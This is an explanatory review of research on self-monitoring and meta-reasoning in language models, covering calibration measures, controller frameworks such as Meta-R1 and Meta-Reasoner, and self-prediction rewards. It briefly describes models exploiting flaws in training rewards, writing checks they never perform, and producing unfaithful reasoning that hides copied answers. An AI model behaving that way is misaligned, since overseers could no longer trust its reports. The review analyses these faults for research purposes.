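# Building self-monitoring and meta-reasoning into language models

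## What it means for a language model to monitor its own reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Self-monitoring means that something in or around the network tracks how the reasoning is going, and that this information can change what happens next. Psychologists call the human version metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to control it. Meta-reasoning is reasoning about how to reason, such as deciding which method to try, whether a step is valid and when to stop. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have tried to build both into language models. Some want models that catch their own mistakes, while others want models whose reasoning people can inspect. A method that achieves the first goal may not help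 with the second.

### How a model arrives at an answer

To produce text, the model picks one token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Given the problem 17 × 24, it may answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token, so the chain gives the model extra computation and a place to keep partial results. Nothing in this procedure marks which steps are correct, so a wrong partial product becomes input to the next step just as a right one would.

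Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's weights so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text. If the model gives the true next token probability *p*, its loss is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Pretraining always compares the model's predictions with text that someone else wrote, so it never penalizes the model for failing to notice a mistake in an answer the model itself generated.

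Pretraining does teach something close to this indirectly. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of many questions, and those answers are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would lower the loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and compared the largest group's share with how often that group was right. The two matched well for nearly all models that had only been pretrained, even the smallest, when they answered in a word or a sentence. Later training on rewards or human preferences often made the match worse, as did chain of thought on mathematics problems. One explanation for the chain-of-thought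 result is that training can easily correct these probabilities only if the model can estimate, before its first token, which answers it is likely to give. On a hard mathematics problem, it can't estimate this until it has done the working.

A pretrained model carries information about its own uncertainty in the spread of its answers over many samples. A user who sees only one sample cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer 95 times in 100 or only 40 times.

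Ordinary grading gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that when a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At *t* = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so the expected score for an answer with probability *p* of being right is *p* − 9(1 − *p*). This is higher than the zero points for abstaining only when *p* exceeds 0.9. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still lists right-or-wrong scoring among the root causes of misplaced confidence.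 It also notes that training examples that teach a model to admit ignorance can make it withhold facts it has.

### Two levels, with traffic both ways

The standard account of metacognition comes from research on how people judge their own memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a working model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level and updates the meta level's picture of the situation. Control sends the object level instructions that can start an action, let it continue or end it. Neither can replace the other, because control returns no information and monitoring alone cannot change the object level.

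Take 17 × 24 again. The object level splits the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 64, and adds them to get 404. The meta level runs a cheap test. Since 7 × 4 = 28, the product has to end in 8, and 404 ends in 4. Noticing the mismatch is monitoring. It does not locate the error, but 17 × 20 is easy to confirm, so suspicion falls on 17 × 4. Control then sends the object level back to that one step instead of to the beginning. The step now gives 68, the total becomes 408, the last digit passes, and the meta level ends the work. (The test is a weak one. It would also have passed 398.)

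In a language model, the same network usually does both the reasoning and the monitoring in one stream of text, so the check is simply more tokens. As a result, the model can write "wait, let me check that" without doing any effective check, because its training text contains many such phrases. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that reflective passages in reasoning models often barely change the model's confidence. It also cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, could not keep track of how long its own reasoning was.

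Nelson and Narens were wary of self-report in people too. They treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, and studied introspection the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope, looking for where it distorts as well as where it is accurate. The distortions can be large. In one experiment, students studied each item until they felt sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. Such reports matter even when they are wrong because people act on them, as these students did when they stopped studying.

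Researchers on language models use the word "metacognition" loosely, and a survey by Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition. Many papers apply it to any loop in which a model reflects on a draft and revises it. Others use it for a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations, or for its internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. One author reserves "meta-reflection" for a model that maintains its performance by changing strategy when the task changes, and wants observable signs of the switch. The survey covers all of these uses, which is reasonable for a survey, but readers could easily draw false comparisons between results. Two papers can both report better metacognition when one raised scores on mathematics problems and the other measured confidence.

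*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines awareness as a functional capacity to represent and reason about one's own states, capabilities and surroundings. Showing that a model is aware in this sense would not show whether it is conscious.

### How researchers train a model and read its insides

Most attempts to add monitoring start from a pretrained model and train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect examples of the behaviour they want and continue next-token training on them. If the examples are worked solutions in which someone finds and corrects an error, the model learns to produce similar text. It may not learn to detect its own errors, because the loss still measures only how well it predicts the tokens in the examples.

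In reinforcement learning, a model generates text and is trained on a score for that text. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version in work on reasoning, samples several attempts at one question and compares their rewards. An attempt with reward *r* receives an "advantage" of (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, with both figures computed over the group. Say a model makes eight attempts at a sum, and the two right attempts receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the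 advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a "let me check" with no actual checking becomes more probable along with the arithmetic if the attempt succeeds.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for either kind of training. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the network computes with *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. Nakkiran and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters to output, directly from the question, the distribution of answers that the underlying model would go on to give. Where the adapter learned this easily, the model tended to be well calibrated, as their explanation predicts.

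Researchers can also examine a model's internals without changing its weights. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and those passed from layer to layer are its hidden states. A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum converted to a probability, that researchers train to read some property from the activations. To build a probe for correctness, they record the activations during many attempts, label each attempt right or wrong, and fit the probe's weights. If the probe then works on new attempts, the activations contain information about correctness, though the model itself may not use it. Liu and colleagues describe a probe whose signal improved decisions about when to call an outside tool, and they note that the gain came from external intervention, not from the model's own judgement.

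### Measuring confidence

Suppose three models give identical answers to five questions and differ only in the confidence they attach. The figures are invented.

| Question | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| **Calibration error** | | 0 points | 39 points | 22 points |
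| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure calibration error, answers are grouped by confidence. The error is the average gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer and gets 60% right, so its error is zero. Model C gives two answers at 90%, both right (a gap of 10 points); two at 70%, one of them right (20 points); and one at 50%, which is wrong (50 points). Its error is (2 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 50) / 5 = 22 points.

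AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Three right answers and two wrong ones form six right-wrong pairs. Model C gives the right answer higher confidence in five pairs and equal confidence in the sixth, so its AUROC is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

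Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Model B is far too confident in its wrong answers, yet a user who knows that it gives 95 to right answers and 90 to wrong ones can tell them apart every time. A simple conversion table would correct Model B's scores, but no table could make Model A's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a similar example of a respondent who assigns 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. They call the ability to separate the two metacognitive sensitivity. They argue that users need both calibration and sensitivity, because without calibration they misread the scores, and without sensitivity they can't use the scores to identify wrong answers.

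Real models tend to have Model B's fault. When researchers ask models to state their confidence, the answer is mostly too high, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The ratings are also coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78% of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

AUROC also has a flaw. A model that is better at the task tends to score higher on it because the model has clearer evidence on which to base its confidence. Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the task sensitivity (d′) that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ shows how much of the available information the model used in its ratings, with a ratio of 1 meaning all of it. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice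 tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and every ratio was between 0.5 and 1.

The measure requires a two-way choice. Early versions of Cacioli's paper applied it to open-ended factual questions, where the ratio is near 1 by construction, and he has since replaced the measure. He also found that his automatic grader had marked wordy correct answers as wrong. Once he corrected this, his earlier result that less accurate models had more informative confidence no longer held. Several statements about efficiency in the survey by Liu and colleagues appear to rely on those earlier versions.

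### Four results that are easy to confuse

A method that adds monitoring might improve a model's answers, its confidence estimates, the accuracy of its self-reports, or the faithfulness of its reasoning text, meaning how closely the written steps reflect what determined the answer. Evidence that a method improves one of these is weak evidence that it improves the others.

A model's answers often improve without a matching improvement in its ability to judge them. For example, its accuracy on multiplication might rise from 60% to 80% while it reports 99% confidence in every answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT report that ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning improves performance but harms calibration. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on digit-manipulation tasks in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made self-assessment worse.

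A model can also estimate its confidence well without answering well. Among pretrained models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Similarly, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a public test of factual recall, does not have the lowest "hallucination rate". This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

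An accurate self-report is easy to confuse with a confidence rating. If a model answers 404 to 17 × 24 in 95 samples out of 100 and says its answer is 95% settled, it describes its own behaviour correctly, but 95% is a very poor estimate of its chance of being right, since the answer is 408. Liu and colleagues call the match between expressed and internal uncertainty "faithful calibration" and distinguish it from ordinary calibration. An accurate report counts as introspection only if it depends causally on the internal state. A model could instead give 95% because its training text describes models as consistent on short arithmetic problems.

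A model can also report on things other than its confidence, such as how much weight different factors carried in its decisions. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-5 could do this about as well as people can, an ability the older GPT-4o lacked. Such reports could be accurate even if all the model's decisions were bad.

A chain of thought for 17 × 24 that contains the error 17 × 4 = 64 and ends in 404 may be entirely faithful, since that error produced the answer. If the prompt includes the correct answer, 408, the model may copy it and write partial products that played no part in producing it. High confidence in the answer is then justified, but the text misleads anyone who reads it to find out how the model works. To detect this, an experimenter has to change the hint or the steps and see whether the answer changes.

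### Where monitoring can attach

One option is a supervising controller, a separate program or model that follows the reasoning as it unfolds and sends instructions to continue, change method or stop. This option most closely matches Nelson and Narens's model because the two levels are separate components. Some designs divide the work more finely than others. Yan and colleagues' proposal, for example, distinguishes self-awareness, monitoring, evaluation and regulation. If a controller reads only the reasoning text, its judgments can be wrong when that text is misleading.

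A model can also learn to monitor itself through its training reward. In Damani and colleagues' method, the model writes a confidence *q* beside its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as 1 − (*q* − 1)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. The model's expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, its true chance of being right. After training, the model needs no supervisor because its weights encode what it learned. The formula has no term for the reasoning text, so that text can drift during training.

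A third place for self-monitoring is the model's written output. Researchers train the model to criticise its own answer and perhaps revise it, or to describe its own behaviour and aims. The main attraction is that people can read the result, but this is also where imitated checking is most easily mistaken for real checking.

Finally, monitoring can draw on the network's internal states. Probes or added modules can read the activations, or training can teach the model to put its internal states into words. A probe does not depend on whether the model can or will describe itself, but it requires access to the activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Internal signals can also mislead. The simplest is the probability the model gave to its own words, which Cacioli cautions is partly a measure of fluency. People make a similar mistake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive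 Science's *Metacognition* describes how, in hurried reasoning, the ease with which an answer comes to mind creates an illusion that it is correct.

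## Frameworks that join planning, monitoring and control

Besides looking for mistakes, a supervising controller can assess a problem before the model starts, choose a method, interrupt the work and decide when to stop. Several research groups have tried to combine these jobs in one system, usually with a division of labour taken from psychology.

### A proposal in four modules

*LLMs Need a Bayesian Meta-Reasoning Framework for More Robust and Generalizable Reasoning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the broadest of these designs. It starts from four weaknesses of current models. Models often express confidence without recognising the limits of their knowledge, and they apply the same strategy to easy and hard problems. In training, they learn to exploit flaws in the reward instead of to reason. They also absorb new knowledge inefficiently, especially when sources conflict. The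 paper proposes four modules to address these weaknesses, and a companion reading guide, *LLM MetaReasoning*, gives the goal of each.

Before the model attempts a task, the self-awareness module estimates whether the model can solve it and drafts a strategy from skills the model already has. The monitoring module then scores individual steps to steer the search towards better continuations. Yan and colleagues want these scores to come from the model's internal signals and from self-play, in which the evaluator changes along with the model it evaluates. They hope that a changing evaluator will be harder to exploit than a fixed reward.

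Once the chain of thought is complete, the evaluation and regulation module checks the whole chain for mistakes and repairs it with help from other problems that need the same reasoning. For example, a mistake in a solution about two taps filling a bath may be easier to find next to a correct solution about two painters sharing a job, because both problems require adding rates.

Those modules handle one task at a time. Meta-reflection uses Bayesian updating to carry what the system learns from one task to the next. The system starts with a prior, the probability it assigns before seeing the evidence, and then revises it. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability that writing a short program suits counting problems, and then solves one that way. If a program would succeed 80% of the time when the approach suits such problems and 40% when it doesn't, the probability rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 ×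 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 67%. The system would start the next counting problem with that figure as its prior.

Yan and colleagues argue for this design and review existing methods that might supply its parts, but they do not test it as a working system. Their reading guide notes that ready-made critique prompts tend to produce shallow feedback, that trained critics may find a wrong step without explaining it, and that models can be "stubborn" about revising in response to a critique. Another position paper, *Agentic AI systems should be making Bayes-consistent decisions*, describes the value of Bayesian methods inside language-model inference as still unclear, but makes a stronger case for using them in the control layer, the software that decides which tool to call or how much computation to use.

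To save computation, the guide recommends work on compressing reasoning into the network's hidden states, so that the model writes fewer of its steps in words. This would make the reasoning harder to read and leave less text for a person or a second model to check.

### Meta-R1, step by step

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds and tests a narrower design. Its object level is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Its meta level is Qwen2.5-Instruct, a much smaller model that answers quickly without long reasoning. This model has 1.5 billion parameters, or 3 billion in the Meta-R1 Pro version. It is instructed through prompts and a few examples, so the method needs no further training.

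In the first stage, planning, the small model rewrites the problem as a list of known facts, a goal and a set of constraints, then rates it easy, medium or hard. The rating determines how many steps the reasoning model may take and which of three strategies it should use: an ordinary chain of thought, a "chain of draft" made of very brief notes, or an answer with almost no written reasoning. The small model's ratings of competition problems generally followed the official difficulty levels but did not separate them clearly.

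The reasoning model then works in chunks of one or more paragraphs. After each chunk, a program counts words from two lists. Words such as "let" and "assume" tend to accompany derivations, so the program treats them as pointers to possible factual errors. "Wait" and "alternatively" tend to accompany a change of approach, and point to possible errors of method. The program divides each count by the number of tokens in the chunk and applies this rule:

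| Condition after a chunk | What the small model checks |
|---|---|
| share of factual words > *τ*(fact) | facts and calculations |
| share of thinking words > *τ*(think) | method |
| more than *Θ* chunks since the last check | both |
| none of these | nothing |

If the threshold were 2% (an invented figure), a 300-token chunk containing "wait" and "alternatively" nine times in total would exceed it, at 3%, so the small model would check the method.

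In a factual check, the small model looks for contradictions, broken constraints, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and wrong arithmetic. In a check of method, it looks for loops, lack of progress, and strategies dropped too early or changed too often. If it finds a problem, it writes advice that names the error and suggests a remedy. The controller then inserts this advice directly into the reasoning by setting the probability of each successive advice token to 1 and all others to 0 until the whole message is in place. The reasoning model's system prompt includes a notice to expect such messages.

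When the reasoning model has used up its steps, the controller inserts a statement that the model has finished thinking, and the model answers from what it has worked out so far. Dong and colleagues take this idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people stop searching once they find a solution that is good enough.

The trigger's weakness is that word counts measure how a model writes and only loosely whether it is right. If a model states that 17 × 4 = 64 without writing "wait", the mistake may go unchecked until the interval *Θ* runs out. A model that hesitates over a correct step will set off a check immediately.

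### How much Meta-R1 gains

Dong and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (a contest for strong secondary-school students). These are the averages over the three, with the most accurate rival method for each model size:

| | 14B accuracy | 14B tokens | 32B accuracy | 32B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 84.0% | 5,691 | 87.4% | 4,588 |
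| Meta-R1 | 85.7% | 3,831 | 88.2% | 3,302 |
| Meta-R1 Pro | 87.0% | 3,941 | 89.5% | 3,478 |
| Best rival | 84.9% (DEER) | 4,690 | 89.2% (Soft Thinking) | 3,593 |

The token savings are large at both model sizes, but the accuracy gain is less certain. With the 14B model, Meta-R1 Pro adds 2.0 points on GSM8K, 1.3 on MATH500 and 5.6 on AIME 2024, so AIME accounts for more than 60% of the average improvement. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5.6 points is fewer than two problems. DEER, which lets the model stop reasoning early and uses no second model, also scored 70.0% on AIME, though it used 10,335 tokens compared with Meta-R1 Pro's 8,020.

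The abstract reports an advantage of up to 27.3% over other methods. That figure matches the same small test, where Meta-R1 Pro's score of 70.0% is 27.3% higher in relative terms than the 55.0% of the weakest baseline, a model trained with a penalty for long answers. The abstract also reports that token use falls to 15.7–32.7% of the original amount, but the averages show that it falls by 24.2–32.7%, as the results section correctly states.

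With the 32B model, the framework's accuracy lead over the best rival, Soft Thinking, shrinks to 0.3 points. Soft Thinking has no planner or monitor. It feeds the model weighted blends of tokens instead of single tokens, which makes the reasoning harder for people to read. The framework has nearly the opposite effect on readability.

Dong and colleagues also removed one stage at a time, using the 14B model with the smaller checker. On GSM8K, removing the checks during reasoning lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 94.5% and token use from 691 to 650. Removing either planning or the step limit lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points but raised token use to more than 970. The pattern was the same on MATH500. Planning and the step limit thus account for most of the token savings, and the checks for most of the accuracy gain. Because the experiment removed all the checks together, it can't show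 whether using word counts to time the checks works better than checking at regular intervals.

A bigger checker hardly helped the 14B reasoning model. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter checker to a 7-billion one did not improve accuracy and used 14.4% more tokens, while a 14-billion one added only 0.1 points. If the checker were finding real mathematical errors, a stronger one should presumably find more. The test sets may be too easy to show this, since the reasoning model already gets about 95% of their problems right. Or much of the benefit may come from interrupting the model and making it look again, whatever the advice.

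### Learning which instruction to give

Meta-R1 intervenes by a fixed rule, whereas the controller in *Meta-Reasoner* (Sui, He et al., 2025) learns from experience which instruction works in which situation. After each round, the model condenses its recent reasoning into a progress report. The controller receives only this report and chooses an instruction, such as to continue, go back to the point of an error, restart with another method or split the task into smaller ones. The model follows the instruction in the next round, a judge scores the progress, and the controller updates its estimates of how well the instructions work.

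Statisticians call this a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" of the casino. Each instruction is like the arm of a slot machine. The controller has to learn which arms pay well, but each pull reveals the payoff of only one. To choose, it first converts the progress report into a list of numbers, *x*, and then gives each instruction *s* a score:

*x*ᵀ*θ̂*ₛ + *c* √(*x*ᵀ*A*ₛ⁻¹*x*)

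The term before the plus sign is the expected reward, with the weights *θ̂*ₛ estimated from earlier rounds. The term after it is a bonus for uncertainty. *A*ₛ summarises the situations in which the controller has already used the instruction, so the square root is large when the controller has rarely used it on reports like *x*. Sui and colleagues set *c* to 0.2. Suppose "continue" has an expected reward of 0.62 and an uncertainty of 0.10, while "restart" has 0.55 and 0.60. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.67, so the controller restarts, partly to learn how well restarting works.

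The judge is also a language model, by default Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sui and colleagues use different models for solving and judging because a model may score its own work too highly. Task completion counts for 40% of the score, quality of progress for 30%, and efficiency and adherence to the chosen strategy for 15% each. The controller therefore learns which instructions the judge scores highly, and these are the useful ones only to the extent that the judge is accurate.

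In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solved 4% of the puzzles with a single chain of thought and 89% with Meta-Reasoner. This comparison favors Meta-Reasoner, which allows up to 30 rounds per puzzle. Taking the best of 100 separate chains gave 49%, and MACM, a system in which several agents refine the reasoning together, reached 80% with the same model.

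The system's freedom to write new instructions seems to have mattered more than the bandit that chooses among them. When Sui and colleagues removed the bandit and asked a language model to choose the instruction directly, accuracy was still 82%. With the bandit restricted to five fixed instructions, accuracy was 72%, and with three it was 65%. The full system, which can add its own instructions, used 14 different ones on this game.

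### One model, three phases

*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) mostly uses a single prompt instead of a separate controller. The prompt divides the model's work into three phases from the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. The model plans by restating the task and outlining an approach, monitors its reasoning for errors as it works, and then evaluates the result.

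Whether this helped depended on the model. Llama-3-8B, which doesn't reason at length by default, scored 80.7% on GSM8K with a plain prompt but 69.6% with the three phases. Elenjical and colleagues suspect that the format interfered with the mathematics. On CorrectBench, which they use as a test of finding and correcting errors, the phases raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but asking it to think step by step gave 75.0%. Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, scored just under 92% on GSM8K both with and without the phases.

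Elenjical and colleagues also tried a router. The same model first labels each question FAST or SLOW, and only the SLOW ones get the three phases. Adding the router cut Llama's score on CorrectBench from 68.1% to 57.3%. The router apparently classified questions by surface features, so it labelled short but tricky ones FAST, and no later step could change the label. On GSM8K, Llama's scores with and without the router are identical to the second decimal, as they would be if the router had labelled every problem SLOW. The router has to estimate difficulty before the model starts working on the question, which is also when Meta-R1 sets its step limit.

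The paper's most striking claim is a threefold increase in successful self-correction. It comes from a study in which people read Qwen's answers to 580 pairs of prompts. The model corrected 12 of the 24 initial errors in its three-phase answers (50%), compared with 7 of the 43 in its answers to the other prompts (16%). However, the second figure pools three baselines. The model corrected only 1 of 20 errors with the weakest, the standard prompt, and 3 of 12 with chain of thought. If the three-phase prompt were no better than chain of thought at recovery, a gap as large as the one observed between them would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

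With the baseline prompts, the model acknowledged a possible error in 22 of the 43 cases but located the fault in only 12. With the three-phase prompt, it acknowledged a possible error in 15 of 24 cases and located the fault in 14. If this pattern holds in a larger sample, the three-phase prompt's main benefit is helping the model find the mistake once it has noticed that something is wrong.

### Why readers' trust does not show faithfulness

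In the same study, leaving out ties, readers preferred the three-phase answer in 84% of comparisons for trustworthiness, 84% for self-awareness and 80% for practical use. The readers were volunteers at the researchers' institute who had, or were studying for, at least an undergraduate degree. They did not know which prompt had produced which answer, and the order was random.

These precautions protect the comparison from bias towards a named method, but it still cannot test faithfulness, because each reader saw only the question and two pieces of text. The same worked solution can be faithful in one run and unfaithful in another if, in the second, the model settled on its answer before writing the steps. A reader must rate the solution the same in both runs, because only altering the steps could distinguish them.

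The self-awareness rating has another problem. It was based on how explicitly a response showed the model monitoring itself and recognising its limits, and the three-phase prompt includes an instruction to write a monitoring phase. A model that follows this instruction will tend to score well, even if its check is only a sentence saying that everything looks correct. Blinding didn't remove this cue, because raters could still see the phases in the text.

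The trust rating carries some information, because Elenjical and colleagues asked readers to favour reasoning whose expressed certainty matched its correctness, and an educated reader can often judge that on problems like these. Fewer of the three-phase answers contained errors, too (4.1% against 7.4% for the pooled baselines). But the difference from chain of thought alone was not statistically significant, and the prompts' accuracies on the two full test sets were less than a percentage point apart. Readers chose the three-phase text over chain of thought 82% of the time, so much of that preference must come from how the text reads. A style that raises trust more than it raises accuracy could leave people less careful with wrong answers.

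### What a log of checks records

In Meta-R1 and Meta-Reasoner, the controller is separate software, so it can log when it intervened, what triggered it and what instruction it gave. Unlike an ordinary chain of thought, this log doesn't rely on the reasoning model to describe itself. An engineer could use the log to find out whether a system restarts too often or its checks miss a whole class of errors. Think²'s record is less useful because the same model writes both the work and the account of checking it.

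Even a controller's log may record a decision without the reason for it. Sui and colleagues pair each instruction with a diagnosis. They pair going back, for example, with mistakes in intermediate steps. The controller, however, goes back because a formula over *x* gave that instruction the highest score. Anyone who has the stored numbers can repeat the calculation exactly, but the numbers in *x* aren't labelled with what they represent, so repeating it doesn't confirm that there was a mistake.

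Meta-R1 inserts advice only when the small model confirms an error, so a chunk that passed inspection looks the same in the reasoning text as one that was never inspected. A useful log would also list the checks that found no errors.

Advice recorded in the log may have had no effect. The reasoning model may continue as if the message weren't there, or repeat its wording and carry on with the old plan. Researchers could test this by restarting the model from the same point several times with the advice, without it, and with irrelevant advice of the same length. If the answers hardly differ, the advice did little. Inserted text can also mislead readers when the reasoning is separated from the log. If the step limit runs out and the controller inserts a sentence such as "I have finished thinking", a reader will probably take it as the model's own judgement.

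The biggest limitation of all three systems is that they read only text. If the model copies 408 from a hint and writes correct partial products to match, every check passes, and the log is accurate but does not include the hint.

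## Rewarding a model for predicting its own results

Reinforcement learning already produces most of the data needed to test a model's self-knowledge. To train a model on a mathematics problem, researchers sample many solutions and grade each one, which shows how often the model solves it. They can also ask the model to predict its success rate and reward it for coming close. The prediction then serves as an auxiliary objective, a training goal added to the main one.

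*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work at Anthropic. The researchers added an output to models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output partly predicted which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions the models would get right, though its probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

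A model could also learn to predict its own results by learning which questions are hard for any model, without learning anything about itself. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, but training a model on its own results instead of the other's gave only a small advantage.

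### How MAPR marks a prediction

In *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, Kim, Jang and Yang (2026) add a reward for self-prediction to ordinary training. They call the method MAPR (Meta-Awareness via Predictive Reward) and first posted it in October 2025 as MASA.

The model receives each problem in two separate prompts. One asks for a solution, and the model writes 16 of them. The other asks the model to think about the problem and predict three things: how many attempts out of eight would succeed, how many tokens a correct solution would take, and which mathematical concepts it would use. The model writes eight sets of predictions. A program marks the solutions against the known answer and then uses them to mark the predictions:

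| Prediction | Compared with | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| pass rate *p̂* | *p*, the share of the 16 solutions that are right | 0.01^\|*p* − *p̂*\| |
| length | the shortest and longest correct solutions | 1 if between them, otherwise 0 |
| concepts | the text of all 16 solutions | share of the listed concepts that appear in more right solutions than wrong ones |

The total reward is the average of the three rewards. Suppose 12 of the 16 solutions are right, so *p* is 0.75, and the model predicts that four attempts in eight would succeed, so *p̂* is 0.5. The pass-rate reward is 0.01^0.25, or 0.316. If the predicted length falls in the range and two of three listed concepts qualify, the total is (0.316 + 1 + 0.667) / 3 = 0.66. A correct pass-rate prediction would raise the total to 0.89.

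GRPO then compares the eight predictions with one another, as it does the 16 solutions, and both comparisons update the same weights. The targets change as the model improves. A problem with a pass rate of 0.2 early in training may reach 0.7 later, so a memorised prediction soon becomes inaccurate.

The length reward gets harder to earn as the number of correct solutions falls. With 12 correct solutions, the range may cover thousands of tokens and be easy to hit. With one, the range is a single number, and with none the reward is always zero. The concept reward excludes anything named in the problem, so the model can't earn it by copying words from the question. Predicting these concepts also depends less on self-knowledge than predicting the pass rate does, because a concept that appears mostly in correct solutions is a good hint about how to solve the problem.

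### Where the accuracy gain comes from

Kim and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with and without the predictions and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages are in percent:

| Model | GRPO alone | With MAPR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 55.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8 | 60.6 | 3.8 |

The abstract gives the 4B model's improvement as 13.04%, but an increase from 42.5 to 49.5 is 16.5%. The abstract also reports an 83% gain on the AIME 2025 contest, where the score rose from 11.8% to 21.6%, or about three more problems out of 30. The 4B model's score fell by about a point on Minerva, one of the six benchmarks.

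Gains elsewhere were smaller. Adding MAPR to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems on which every solution got the same mark, raised the 8B model's average from 53.3 to 55.9. (The paper prints 55.01, which does not match its six scores.) Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gained less than two points on average over four benchmarks. Outside mathematics, the 14B model gained about one point on logic and science and 0.6 on programming.

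The 4B result may also be fragile. The published margins of error come from sampling one trained model 32 times, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. When Kim and colleagues changed the base of the pass-rate formula from 0.01 to 0.005, the 4B average dropped to 43.7, barely above GRPO alone. In the example above, that change would lower the pass-rate reward only from 0.316 to 0.266. The 8B model's average hardly changed. Either the smaller model is very sensitive to this setting or its training runs differ a lot by chance.

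Kim and colleagues argue that the model improved at mathematics because it became better at predicting its own results. With GRPO alone, the model kept predicting pass rates above 80% while its real rate was far lower. The MAPR model began equally overconfident, but its predictions fell until about step 80 and then matched its results. Its accuracy rose fastest between steps 80 and 120. Across pairs of checkpoints, accuracy also rose more steeply with the prediction reward than with the number of training steps. Both patterns are correlations within a single training process, and a model that came to understand the problems better would probably improve both at solving them and at predicting its results.

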